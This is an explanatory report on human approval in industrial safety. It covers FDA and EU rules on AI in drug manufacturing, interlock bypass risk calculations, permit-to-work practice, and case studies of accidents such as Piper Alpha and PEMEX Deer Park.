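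The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against a second source, such as another sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. At the solvent tank, that means a second reading, independent of the gauge. They also suggest asking the AI to document its reasoning, but the second reading is the better check because the agencies concede that it is unclear whether current explanation techniques are adequate for these environments.

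### Safety regulators and standards

OSHA has no standard specific to AI, but its process safety standard still applies to a plant that installs AI. A new AI tool in the controls of a covered process should therefore go through management of change like any other software revision. Updates are harder to handle, because a supplier that hosts a model remotely may replace it overnight, and the site could run for a week with a change that nobody there knew about or approved. The purchase contract should require notice of updates or let the site decide when to accept them.

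In its published regulatory approach to AI, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act to AI as it does to other technology. Employers should assess the risks of any AI use that affects health and safety, including cybersecurity threats, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE does not require any approval to come from a person.

Engineers would normally look to technical standards for the detail, but these have not kept up with AI. IEC 61508, the general standard from which IEC 61511 derives, long predates LLMs and recommends against AI-based fault correction in software for all but the least demanding safety functions. In 2024 ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published a technical report, TR 5469, that classifies AI by how far existing safety standards can deal with it and by how directly it affects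 a safety function. The report sets no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to supply them, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. It was still in draft in 2025, so anyone who wants to cite it in a contract should first check with a national standards body whether it has been published. It covers functional safety, the design of automatic protections, so it may be of limited help with an office tool that advises the person signing a bypass form.

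### Who approves a medicine

Drug factories have the most developed rules. Drug law already reserves more approvals for humans than process-safety law does, and European and American regulators have begun to apply it to AI. The EU AI Act adds little for drug factories, because its Annex I does not include medicines law.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), the minimum rules for making drugs. Under 21 CFR 211.22, every manufacturer must have a quality control unit, usually called the quality unit. It approves or rejects ingredients, packaging, labels and finished products, as well as every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. It also has authority to review production records for errors, and its responsibilities must be in writing. The regulations define the unit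 as "any person or organizational element" that the firm designates, so the approval belongs to a function rather than a named individual.

The rules are more specific for some documents. The master production record is the template from which the factory makes every batch. Under 21 CFR 211.186, one person must prepare and sign it, and a second person must independently check and sign it. A company that lets software write the record still needs both signatures.

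EU law goes further by reserving the final approval to an individual. Under Directive 2001/83/EC and Annex 16 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), a Qualified Person must certify each batch of medicine before it goes on sale. The directive normally requires a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, chemistry or a related science, and usually two years of practical experience. Annex 16 allows the Qualified Person to delegate many of the checks to trained staff or rely on other sites' confirmations, but not to delegate the certification. Member states can suspend a Qualified Person who faces proceedings for failing in these duties. Of the approvals described so far, only the nuclear senior operator's comes with comparable demands on the individual.

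### The Purolea warning letter

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic products, including two labelled for relief of shingles and genital herpes. FDA inspected it from 28 to 30 October 2025 and issued a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on 2 April 2026. According to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), this was the first time FDA had cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI in meeting its CGMP duties.

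Much of the letter covers problems unrelated to AI. The investigators found insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading-bay door that opened directly onto the manufacturing area. Purolea released products without testing them for microbes, and relied on its suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Its quality unit had not ensured that procedures existed or that staff followed them (211.22(d)), that anyone reviewed batch records before release (211.22(a)), or that production controls were adequate (211.100(a)).

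The owner told the investigators that the company used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. It had used them to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which together set out what a product should contain and how to make it. Nobody had properly reviewed these documents for accuracy or compliance. FDA cited this as a violation of 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications.

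The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed its products without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. FDA requires this validation under 211.100. When the investigators pointed out the violation, the owner replied that she had not known of the requirement because the AI agent never told her.

In this exchange, the AI's advice omitted process validation, which is a harder problem than the unreviewed documents. A careful reader can find a wrong figure in a specification by comparing it with the regulations, but somebody who reviewed only what the agents had written could have approved every page without noticing that validation was missing. Catching the omission required knowing beforehand that validation was necessary.

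Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time FDA wrote. FDA told the company that if it starts again and uses AI for CGMP work, any output or recommendation from an AI agent "must be reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of the quality unit. The regulation FDA cites, 211.22, does not contain the word "human", so this requirement is FDA's explicit interpretation of it. A warning letter gives only FDA's view of one company's violations, and a court might read 211.22 differently. Still, any US drug manufacturer that lets software clear its procedures can now expect the same objection.

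The letter sets a condition for future AI drafting instead of banning it. This supports the reading of Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), who took FDA's complaint to be that nobody reviewed the documents. She added that nobody at the company knew enough to recognise when the AI was wrong. Appointing a reviewer would therefore not have been enough for Purolea unless that person understood drug manufacturing.

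### Draft Annex 22 and the dispute over LLMs

The EU's draft Annex 22 would add a chapter on AI in drug factories to its good manufacturing practice (GMP) guide. The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, a network of medicines inspectorates, consulted on it from 7 July to 7 October 2025. The consultant Sachin Bhandari explains the draft in the Pharmaceutical Online article *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

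The draft covers critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these it allows only models that are static (they do not keep learning during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). An image classifier that rejects cracked vials could qualify. Generative AI and LLMs "should not be used in critical GMP applications". A factory may use them in non-critical work if qualified people are responsible for checking that the output suits its purpose.

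Human review has a role in critical uses too. A company may test a model less thoroughly if an operator makes the final decision, but it must then include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use, and monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. The operator may have to review every output, depending on how critical the use is and how well the company has tested the model. The draft also suggests having the model mark low-confidence cases as "undecided", so that they go to a person. Before testing starts, an expert in the process must set acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces, so the company has to measure how well people do the job today.

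Pharmaceutical Online also carries Bhandari's account of a client that used AI to classify deviations, or departures from approved procedures. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. A periodic review then showed that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as medium or low risk, though some deserved a high rating. Its developers had trained it on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging, and the tool scored events low when it did not find words such as "sterile". The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on. This is one consultant's recollection of one client, but the failure is plausible, and no approver could have seen it by looking at a single classification.

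The strongest argument for excluding LLMs is that they may answer the same question differently on different occasions, which makes test results a weaker guide to how they will perform later. CISA and its partners note that engineers usually build some randomness into LLM output deliberately. But developers can reduce that randomness, and a consistent model can still be wrong. A static, deterministic model would have kept underrating the packaging site's deviations indefinitely. The draft requires a model to do at least as well as the process it replaces. That seems a better test than the type of model, and regulators could apply it to LLMs too. It would be hard to apply in practice, though, because many factories have never measured how often their own reviewers are right.

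Respondents to the consultation also wanted the rules to allow more use of generative AI, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has been reconsidering the exclusion. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reported before the event that the EMA had scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert advice on guardrails, risk-based controls, accountability and human oversight. The EMA planned to broadcast the first day and hold a closed discussion within the group drafting the annex on the second, with a report to follow.

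EMA said in February 2026 that the draft of Annex 22 had drawn about 1,300 comments and that it expected a final text by the end of the year. The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November, when Pharmaceutical Online published Bhandari's column. A factory choosing an AI tool before the final version appears can reasonably start measuring its reviewers and documenting their role, since both would be useful under almost any wording. It should be more cautious about using an LLM for a critical task, which the final annex could still prohibit.

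## Approving the bypass of a safety interlock

OSHA's process safety standard does not define the "necessary means" that make it acceptable to run with a failed interlock, so engineers usually turn to IEC 61511. Clause 11 covers the design of a bypass, and clause 16 covers its use. Under the 2016 edition, a site must keep compensating measures in place throughout the bypass, set limits such as a maximum duration, and tell operators what to do before, during and after it. The plant may keep running only if a hazard analysis has shown that those measures reduce the risk enough. IEC 61511 does not restrict approval to a particular job title.

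The American version of 2004 also requires a barrier: "Bypass switches shall be protected by key locks or passwords to prevent unauthorized use." The sentence appears in *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The board treats the standard as good engineering practice that a plant must follow to comply with OSHA's rule. An American company may therefore have to explain why it ignored the standard, even if it never formally adopted it.

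### From the request to a working trip

The solvent tank's trip has failed its test, and operations wants to keep filling the tank during the repair. The request should identify the interlock and give the reason for the bypass, which the approver should treat with some suspicion. Repairing a level switch has a definite end, but "the trip keeps stopping the transfer" may mean that the trip is working correctly, or that its design is wrong and needs a permanent change. The approver should also ask whether the transfers can wait, because the trip needs no substitute if nobody fills the tank until it works again.

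The approver needs to know what would happen if the level rose and nothing closed the inlet valve, and what else the bypass would switch off. If a fire alarm also closes that valve, for example, disconnecting the valve disables both the level trip and the fire shutdown, while blocking only the level switch's signal leaves the fire shutdown working.

The bypass form should describe the compensating measure in enough detail that a stranger could carry it out. For a tank's level interlock, it should state who watches the level, which instrument they use, at what reading they act, and how they stop the flow. The form should give the time limit in hours next to these instructions. When the limit expires, someone should decide again whether to allow the bypass instead of initialling an extension, because the operator who was free to watch the tank on Monday may have other duties by Wednesday.

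Anyone responsible for output has a reason to approve a bypass. Many sites therefore also want agreement from someone who is not responsible for production, such as a process-safety engineer, though this adds little if the second person relies on the first person's judgment. That engineer may be at home during a night shift, so the procedure should either give a number to call or require transfers to stop until morning.

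Most of the people who run the tank during a three-day bypass had no part in approving it. They need to see the bypass on the control-room display, and at handover the outgoing shift should tell them about it, including what the compensating measure is and how many hours of the bypass are left.

Removing the bypass does not prove that the trip works, so the technician should repeat the test that the trip failed, simulating a high level and checking that the inlet valve closes. The operator should keep watching the tank, and the supervisor should keep the form open, until the trip passes.

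### What 72 hours without the trip adds

A calculation with invented numbers for the tank helps in setting the time limit. Suppose that once every two years, or 0.5 times a year, the control system, the alarm and the control-room operator all fail to stop the level from reaching the trip point. Engineers call each such event a demand. Suppose also that the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that it does not work when needed, is 0.01. The tank then overfills 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years.

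If the trip is out of service for 72 of the year's 8,760 hours and nothing replaces it, every demand in that time becomes an overfill. An overfill is then 100 times as likely per hour as normal, and the expected number during the bypass is 0.5 × 72/8760 = 0.0041. The three-day bypass therefore adds about 80% of the tank's normal annual risk.

The same comparison works for any interlock. With a demand rate of D a year, normal operation produces D × PFD accidents a year, and a bypass of H hours produces D × H/8760. The two are equal when

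H = PFD × 8760

The demand rate has cancelled out, which helps because it is often the least well-known number at a plant. The exact figures are slightly higher, since a working trip would also have missed a few demands during those hours. The last column of the table assumes a substitute that fails one time in ten.

| PFD of the interlock | Hours of bypass that carry a normal year's risk, with no substitute | The same, with a substitute that fails one time in ten |
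|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 876 (about five weeks) | 8,760 (the whole year) |
| 0.01 | 88 (under four days) | 876 |
| 0.001 | 9 (about one shift) | 88 |

The more reliable an interlock is, the less time a plant can safely run with it bypassed. This can surprise people who see a very reliable interlock as a sign that the equipment is safe, but a company usually pays for one because the accident it prevents would be severe or because it is needed often.

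The rule compares the risk of a bypass with the plant's risk in a normal year, so an approver can't use it to judge whether that normal risk is small. It also works only if demands are spread evenly over the year, but start-ups and repairs tend to produce more of them. If demands arrive ten times as often during a start-up, the 88 hours fall to 9.

For the tank, it would be better to count transfers than hours, because the level can rise only when someone is filling it. If the site makes 100 transfers a year, each has a 0.5/100 = 0.005 chance of producing a demand. One transfer with the trip bypassed and nothing in its place carries as much overfill risk as a normal year. A 72-hour bypass adds three years' worth of risk if three transfers take place during it, and almost none if there are no transfers.

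The risk from repeated bypasses also adds up. A 72-hour bypass covers 0.8% of a year and raises the trip's average PFD for that year from 0.01 to about 0.018. Six such bypasses in a year raise it to about 0.059, so a trip designed to stop 99 of every 100 demands stops about 94. A different supervisor could approve each bypass and have no reason to worry.

### When an operator's watch deserves credit

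The usual compensating measure is to have an operator watch the level throughout the 72 hours. If the operator fails to stop one rise in ten, the expected number of overfills falls from 0.0041 to 0.00041, or about 8% of a normal year's risk. An overfill is still ten times as likely in any given hour as it was with the trip working.

One failure in ten is a common planning figure for a trained person who has a clear signal, a simple action and enough time. An operator at the solvent tank could easily do worse. The demand rate of 0.5 a year already assumes that somebody in the control room failed to respond to the alarm, so naming the same person as the compensating measure counts them twice. An accurate gauge reading matters just as much. If a sticking gauge causes half of the demands, an operator who watches that gauge will miss all of those and a tenth of the others, a failure rate of 55%.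 The bypass then adds 0.0023 overfills, nearly half a normal year's risk.

The operator also needs a way to stop the flow. The inlet valve did not move in the failed test, and until the technician finds out why, the valve itself must be considered possibly stuck. An operator told to close that valve could see the level rising in good time and still be unable to stop it. A stop button for the pump, within reach of someone with no other duties, would deserve much more credit, as would a temporary level instrument independent of the gauge. If the solvent could rise from the action point to the rim in five minutes and the walk to the button takes four, the credit should be close to zero.

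### A manager who shared the mistake

At a plant in Ontario, California, run by Sterigenics, a company that sterilises medical products, the interlock bypass required a password, and the man who gave it out was authorised to use it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Sterigenics* (2006) describes how the plant's control system fills a sealed chamber with ethylene oxide, an explosive gas, to a concentration of about 40%. The system then pumps much of the gas out to a scrubber and removes the rest with several washes of nitrogen or air. The washes have to be done before the chamber door is opened, because opening it also opens a duct to a pollution-control unit with a naked flame. Operators could abort a cycle themselves, but any other change to the sequence required a manager's password.

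On 19 August 2004, technicians tracing a fault in the gas injection ran a test with 125 pounds of ethylene oxide in an empty chamber. They were eager to return the chamber to service and asked the maintenance supervisor whether they could skip the washes. He agreed and told one of them the password. The technician typed it in and, minutes later, opened the door slightly. Gas reached the flame, which flashed back along the duct, and the chamber exploded. Flying glass injured four people in the control room. Nobody happened to be working near the chambers.

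The first evacuation removes 55–60% of the gas. Of the ten employees investigators interviewed, only managers and senior engineers knew this. The supervisor and the technicians believed that the first evacuation had removed all the gas and that the washes only cleaned it out of the products. Senior staff had assumed that the supervisor, who had the password for his maintenance work, knew enough to decide alone. A 1997 training session had warned that the washes were always necessary, but the supervisor joined the company later.

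A careful approver would have asked how much gas was left. If 60% of 125 pounds had gone, 50 pounds remained, which matches the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's estimate of what was in the chamber. The approver would then have asked how anyone could confirm the answer. No instrument at the plant measured the concentration in the chamber, and without a measurement the safe decision was to run the washes. The password limited who could skip the washes, but it didn't ensure that those people knew what the washes were for. Having an approver from maintenance rather than production didn't help either, because he had the same false belief as the people asking.

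### A bypass that needed nobody's permission

Four months earlier, on 23 April 2004, an explosion at Formosa Plastics in Illiopolis, Illinois, killed five workers. The plant made PVC from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable gas that it handled as a liquid under pressure. An interlock kept each reactor's bottom valve shut while the pressure was above 10 psi (pounds per square inch). In an emergency, operators might need to open the valve under pressure to connect two reactors, so the previous owner, Borden Chemical, had provided an air hose that anyone could attach to the valve. The procedure required a supervisor to authorise use of the hose but not to be present.

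The operator most likely to have used the hose died, so the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) reconstructs what happened from the wreckage and survivors' accounts. He was cleaning reactor D306 and probably went down to the lower floor and stopped at D310, which stood in the same position in another group of four. D310 was in the middle of a batch at roughly 70 psi. When its valve would not open, he apparently thought it was faulty and connected the hose. The shift supervisor told investigators that the operator had not asked for permission.

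If the operator had asked for approval, the supervisor would have needed only the reactor's number and its pressure to judge the request. A reactor open for cleaning holds no pressure, so the interlock would not have kept its valve shut. Needing the bypass was therefore evidence that something was wrong. But the pressure readings were upstairs, and operators on the lower floor did not normally carry radios. Formosa had also removed the group leaders who used to supervise each area, leaving one shift supervisor for the whole plant.

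Formosa had a warning in February 2004, when an operator used the hose without authorisation and mistakenly transferred the contents of a reactor that was still running, releasing vinyl chloride into the air. The company retrained its operators and set a deadline of 1 April for redesigning the bypass, but staff could not agree on a design. The explosion came 22 days after the deadline. A 1992 hazard study for Borden had recommended a supervisor's key and a supervisor present at every bypass, but the owners had adopted neither measure.

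The investigators also considered how the interlock would rate under layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which gives credit only to safeguards that work independently of each other. They concluded that the interlock would probably earn no credit, because anyone could defeat it without leaving a trace. An approval can prevent a bad bypass but can't replace a missing interlock, and the supervisor's authorisation would probably earn no credit either, because LOPA does not count procedures as independent protections.

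After the accident, Formosa's three other American plants required a written permit signed by a manager, a list of substitute safeguards, and a new evaluation every 24 hours. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought that such a policy, together with physical control of the hoses, would likely have prevented the explosion. Locks alone seem less effective. In 2005, each reactor's bottom valve at the company's Delaware City plant had two locks. The cleaning operator held one key and the control-room operator held the other. The control-room operator handed over the second key, as the policy required, and stayed in the control room. The cleaning operator went to the wrong reactor and undid both locks, and about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped.

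### A bypass that became a habit

Some operators at Bayer CropScience in Institute, West Virginia, were used to bypassing an interlock at every start-up. The plant made methomyl, an insecticide, and destroyed the leftovers in a vessel called the residue treater. Methomyl breaks down safely there when it is added gradually to a large volume of hot solvent, but it can react out of control if it collects in a cold vessel and then warms up. Interlocks therefore kept the feed valve closed until the vessel was hot enough, its pressure was acceptable and its contents were circulating.

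The heater often failed to reach the required temperature, so some operators would bypass the interlocks, open the feed when the vessel was about five degrees too cool, and let the heat of the reaction make up the difference. On 28 August 2008, operators were starting up with a replacement vessel and a new control system. They skipped the solvent fill and the heating, and bypassed the temperature interlock. Programmers had also left the circulation interlock bypassed. Feed began to enter the nearly empty vessel at about 4 a.m., and the night crew did not mention it at the 6 a.m. handover. By evening the contents were at 60–65°C instead of the normal 135°C. The vessel burst at 10:33 p.m., killing two operators who had gone to find out why the pressure was rising.

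The U.S. Chemical Safety Board gives inconsistent accounts of who could approve the bypass. It describes the temperature and pressure interlocks as password-protected in one passage, but in another it says staff could bypass them because the new system had no password control. In either case, the operators treated the decision as their own. They knew that opening the feed early had worked before, but not that the feed contained up to 40% methomyl, nearly twice the design figure. They had found no crystals further upstream and concluded that the plant was not yet making any. Laboratory results showed otherwise, but the staff had not reviewed them.

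An approver from outside the control room could have asked for the vessel's level and temperature, the latest laboratory results and a list of every other bypass on the same valve. Any of these would have been a reason to stop. If operators need the same bypass at every start-up, either the heater or the interlock's setting is wrong, and the site should fix it through its change procedure instead of repeatedly approving the bypass. Until then, an approval could at least have set a limit, such as no feed below 130°C. Without a limit, a bypass that operators used for a shortfall of five degrees also allowed one of seventy.

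### What software can find, and what someone has to go and see

An AI tool could have detected several of these problems before anyone had to judge the request. It can compare the bypass log with permits, overdue repairs and the control system's record of disabled signals. At Bayer, that comparison would have shown two bypassed interlocks on one feed valve. The tool can also flag a fifth request for the same bypass, or a redesign that is three weeks late.

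An ordinary database can total the bypass hours and will give the same answer every time. An LLM is useful when the records are inconsistent, for example when one shift writes "high-level trip defeated" and another writes "LSHH jumpered". It can suggest that both entries refer to the same switch. Once a person confirms the match, conventional software can add up the hours.

A search tool can easily retrieve the hazard study, but the result can mislead. The 1993 study for the Sterigenics plant covered the door opening with ethylene oxide inside, and listed the consequence as "no effect" because automated controls would prevent harm. Bayer's 2005 study likewise assumed that the interlocks would work during start-up. An LLM's faithful summary of either entry would have reassured an approver who was about to remove the protection that the entry relied on. The tool should instead show the entry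 with the bypassed interlock struck out of its list of safeguards, so that an engineer has to work out the consequence again.

A tool connected to live readings can do more. Operators had access to D310's pressure and the temperature of Bayer's residue treater, and a simple rule could have blocked either bypass without any AI. But an instrument can be wrong or missing. Sterigenics had no instrument to measure the gas in its chamber. At Bayer, workers had left one valve out of a solvent line and another had a broken stem, and the checks before start-up missed both problems. A tool that relied on records of the plant as designed would have missed them too.

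The approver, or someone the approver trusts, therefore has to check the actual conditions on that shift. At the solvent tank, they have to confirm in person that the second level reading is separate from the gauge and that the pump stops when somebody presses the button. They also have to ask the operator on watch what else they have to do that night. Many of Bayer's operators were working 60 to 70 hours a week before the start-up, and a roster would have shown only that they were present. When the repair is complete, software can report that the bypass signal has cleared, but the technician still has to see the inlet valve close.

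## Issuing and closing a work permit

The bypass approval covers the risk of filling the solvent tank without its trip, but the technician still needs a work permit before opening the failed level switch on the roof.

The usual British reference is HSE's *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* (2005), known as HSG250, which describes good practice for the petroleum and chemical industries. It divides responsibility among several roles. An originator asks for the job, an isolating authority cuts off energy and materials, and an area authority controls the place where the work happens. The permit issuer gives permission to the permit user, who does or leads the work. On a small site one person may hold several of these roles, but nobody should issue a permit to themselves, because no second person would then have looked at the job.

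| Step | Who usually does it | Must someone be at the equipment? |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the job | Originator | Advisable, to read the number off the equipment |
| Isolate | Isolating authority | Yes |
| Test for gas | Trained gas tester | Yes |
| Look for conflicting jobs | Area authority or issuer | Partly: records first, then a look around |
| Visit the site | Issuer or a site checker, with the permit user | Yes |
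| Issue and accept | Issuer and permit user | Not to sign, if both have made the visit |
| Hand over to the next shift | Both shifts | Yes, if the job is unfinished |
| Suspend and resume | Issuer and permit user | Yes |
| Hand back | Permit user, then issuer | Yes |
| Return to service | Area authority | Yes |

### From the request to the start of work

"Repair level trip" is too vague for a permit request. The request should give the tank, the switch's tag number, what the technician will open and with which tools, and where the job stops. If the switch works but the inlet valve is stuck, freeing the valve is a different job that needs its own permit, because it may mean opening pipework that holds solvent.

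To isolate the tank, operations locks off the transfer pump, closes and locks a hand valve on the filling line, and disconnects the power to the switch. Someone should then try to start the pump to check that the right breaker is locked, because looking at the lock won't show this.

The gas tester has to hold the detector at the switch housing, since a clean reading at the foot of the ladder is little evidence that the air on the roof is clear. The tank also pushes vapour out of its vent as the sun warms it, so a good result at seven in the morning may not hold at noon. The permit should therefore record when the tester took the reading and when to repeat it.

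Filling the neighbouring tank would push vapour out of its vent a few metres from the technician. Each job might be safe on its own, so HSG250 calls for cross-references between permits that affect each other. The issuer can compare permits at a desk, but this will miss hazards that have no permit, such as a delivery lorry waiting below with its engine running.

The issuer and the technician should then climb to the roof together and compare the number on the switch with the number on the permit, because the neighbouring tank may have an identical switch. If 20 requests arrive at seven in the morning and each such visit takes 15 minutes, a single issuer will finish the last one at noon. HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* warns of such overloads at the start of shifts and advises sites to spread out the work or provide more authorisers at busy times.

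Under HSG250, the issuer signs to confirm that the isolations and precautions are in place. The permit user signs to confirm that they understand the work and its hazards and have explained them to everyone working under the permit. A foreman can easily sign as permit user when the crew have heard only part of the explanation.

### Handover, suspension and hand-back

If the repair runs into the next shift, HSG250 calls for a new expiry time and fresh signatures to confirm that the plant is still safe to work on and that the people taking over know the hazards.

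Suspending a permit is risky because the next shift can mistake the job for one that is finished or one that nobody has started. This could happen if the technician needs a part that will arrive tomorrow and goes home, leaving the switch housing open. The suspended permit should stay on display in the control room, and nobody should resume work without a new check of the isolations and a new gas test.

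At hand-back, the technician signs that the work is complete and that people and tools are off the roof. The issuer inspects the work area before anyone removes a lock. The trip still has to be tested with the power on and the valve free to move, so operations must remove the isolations before anyone knows whether the repair worked. HSG250 allows for this by separating hand-back, which certifies that the equipment is ready for testing, from cancellation, which certifies that it has passed and is back in service.

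### Approval by rank in China

Under HSG250, permit issuers should be competent, and the company decides how senior they need to be. China's GB 30871-2022, a national standard for hazardous-chemical companies, covers hot work, confined-space entry and several other kinds of "special work". Under this standard, who approves hot work depends on the hazard. ChemLinked's *Safety Specifications of Special Work in Hazardous Chemicals Enterprises (GB 30871-2022)* (2022) lists the standard as replacing the 2014 edition on 1 October 2022. A guide from the Huainan Emergency Management Bureau, a city authority in eastern China, sets out the approvals for each class of hot work.

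| Class of hot work | Approver | Permit valid for |
|---|---|---|
| Special | The head of the company, or someone the head has authorised in writing | 8 hours |
| First | The safety department or a safety manager | 8 hours |
| Second | The workshop where the work takes place | 72 hours |

The special class includes hot work on running equipment in areas with a fire or explosion risk, so welding on the solvent tank while it is in use would probably need the company head's approval. A company may raise a job's approval class but not lower it. The guide is a local summary, so a company in China should confirm the details in the standard. It should also check the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical specification of work safety in confined spaces* (2025), which took effect on 1 May 2026, before sending anyone into a tank.

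Requiring a senior signature makes dangerous hot work inconvenient to request, which may encourage a crew to move the job to a workshop. It also takes the decision away from a supervisor who is under pressure to finish. But the head of a company may know much less about the tank than the supervisor. Huainan's guide partly addresses this by requiring approvers to arrange a site inspection and a fire watcher to confirm the conditions there. The eight-hour limit is probably the more useful rule, because it means somebody must check again on every shift.

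### Piper Alpha and the missing valve

Occidental operated Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. An explosion and fires destroyed it on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Several men who could have explained the first leak died, so Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, had to reconstruct the most likely sequence of events from survivors' evidence and technical tests.

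The platform had two pumps, A and B, for condensate, a flammable liquid that comes out of natural gas. Pump A was out of service that day for planned maintenance. Operators had isolated it under one permit, but the maintenance crew had not yet started. Contractors used the shutdown to remove a relief valve from the pump's pipework for testing, under a separate permit, and covered the open pipe with a blank flange (a plain metal disc). The valve was ready to go back by early evening, but no crane was available to lift it, so the contractors left it for the next day.

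At the shift change, nobody told the night operators that the valve was missing. The permit for the valve work was suspended, and the platform kept suspended permits in the safety office instead of the control room. The two permits did not refer to each other.

Shortly before ten that night, pump B stopped and would not restart. The operators knew that pump A had a maintenance permit and that nobody had taken it apart, so returning it to service was reasonable on the information they had. The blank flange was on a different level from the pump, and nobody standing beside the pump could see it. When the night shift began starting pump A, condensate escaped from the flange, which was not leak-tight, and the vapour exploded.

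A visit to the pump would not have exposed the error. Someone would have had to follow the pump's pipework to where the valve belonged, and nobody had a reason to. A cross-reference on the maintenance permit would have given them a reason. A physical lock would have been a stronger safeguard. If the valve contractors had put their own lock on pump A's electrical isolation, the night shift would have had to find out whose lock it was before starting the pump.

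Cullen found that the platform's crews habitually departed from the permit procedure. At the end of a shift, they often left their permits on the lead operator's desk instead of discussing them. The information about the valve was on paper all evening, but passing it on depended on a conversation that crews were, in practice, no longer required to have.

### PEMEX Deer Park and the pipe five feet away

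On 10 October 2024, contractors at a refinery in Deer Park, Texas, opened a pipe full of hydrogen sulphide, a gas that can kill almost instantly at high concentrations. Two workers died. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release at PEMEX Deer Park Refinery* (2026) explains what happened.

The gas came from a unit with two identical sets of equipment, ARU6 and ARU7. ARU6 was shut down for maintenance while ARU7 kept running. A night crew had closed off ARU6's pipes with 15 blinds, solid metal plates that sit between two flanges. On the morning of the accident, an operator issued a single permit to a day crew from the contractor Repcon to remove all 15.

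Thirteen of the blinds were in pipes with no acid gas, which is the refinery's name for a mixture of about 90% hydrogen sulphide and 10% carbon dioxide. The other two, including Blind 407, were in acid gas piping, and the permit required hose-supplied breathing air for these. The refinery's procedure allowed several jobs on one permit only if their hazards and safeguards were the same. A separate permit for the two acid gas blinds would have required another joint visit just before the crew opened them. GB 30871 is stricter and allows only one operation on one blind per permit.

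The permit also included the condition "Ops present for each break", meaning an operator should be there each time the crew opened a pipe. The operator said he had told the foreman to call someone before opening the acid gas piping. The foreman believed the condition applied only to the first opening of the day and he had verbal permission to carry on. The operator watched the crew finish 12 of the first 13 blinds, left to do other work, and went home after briefing the next shift at about 3:30 p.m. Nobody from the refinery was present when the crew reached Blind 407.

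Two boilermakers (workers who build and repair pressure equipment) found two identical, unlabelled pipes five feet apart. They didn't see the tag for Blind 407, which hung on a railing above them because the flange was hard to reach. They were looking for red locking devices, which marked the blinds in a neighbouring unit where they had worked for the previous ten days. They saw one on the ARU7 flange and started to unbolt that flange. The correct flange had a painted circle and cross from the earlier job, but the refinery didn't require anyone to erase such marks, so a mark could be left over from old work.

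The boilermakers were breathing supplied air as a precaution, so they could not smell the leaking gas, and they had taken off their personal gas detectors, as the refinery's policy allowed. At 4:23 p.m., just over eight hours after the operator issued the permit, the flange burst open. One of the boilermakers died near the ladder. The other victim was working for a different contractor about 250 feet downwind, in a shut-down unit where nobody needed a respirator. The leak lasted almost an hour and released more than 27,000 pounds of gas.

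Someone had ticked the box on the permit to confirm a review of conflicting work. The refinery's procedure also called for a separate form on simultaneous operations, but nobody completed it, and the form gave no guidance on how to assess them. One operator told the CSB, "That box probably gets checked a lot without people even thinking about it." A real review could have delayed the job until fewer people were working downwind.

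The boilermakers thought that everything around them was empty, as it was in the neighbouring unit. Nobody had told them directly that they had moved to a unit that was partly running. The refinery had told their foreman and relied on him to pass it on.

### Why a complete permit can describe the wrong flange

A permit identifies equipment by a name or number. Every entry on a permit for Blind 407 can be correct, including the isolation, the hazards and the breathing air, while the crew is working on a different pipe. Checking the permit against the drawing and the isolation list would not reveal this error, because all three describe the pipe the crew was meant to open.

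The opposite error occurred at Olin's chlorine plant in Freeport, Texas, on 20 May 2025. CSB reports that contractors had a permit to replace rupture disc RD-217N (a plate that bursts to relieve pressure). Operations staff had mistakenly emptied and tagged the pipe around an identical disc, RD-217S. No operator walked to the site with the contractors, who followed the permit and opened the pipe at RD-217N while it was full of liquid chlorine. About 8,000 pounds escaped, and one worker was seriously injured.

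A walkthrough is not always enough either. At PBF Energy's refinery in Martinez, California, in February 2025, an operator completed a walkthrough and hung a yellow tag in the right place. The contractors had no training in what the tag meant and opened a different flange nearby, starting a fire that burned for three days.

The person who will open the equipment therefore has to identify it in person at its location with somebody who knows the plant, and leave a mark that both recognise. PEMEX already did this for cutting pipes, where an operator and the cutting crew signed orange tape at the exact place of the cut, but not for opening flanges. Since the accident, an operator and the worker who will remove the blind must both sign a tag hung on the blind itself, and any worker who takes over must sign too.

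CSB compares this with surgery, where the surgeon marks the patient's skin near the incision. Hospitals that adopted a set of measures including such marking cut the number of cases with identifiable risks of wrong-site surgery by 46% to 63%, depending on the stage of care. These figures are only moderate evidence for refineries because they cover hospitals that took part in the project and count risks rather than wrong-site operations. But signed tags cost very little, and the three accidents show that the cheaper methods can fail badly.

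### What AI could add to a permit

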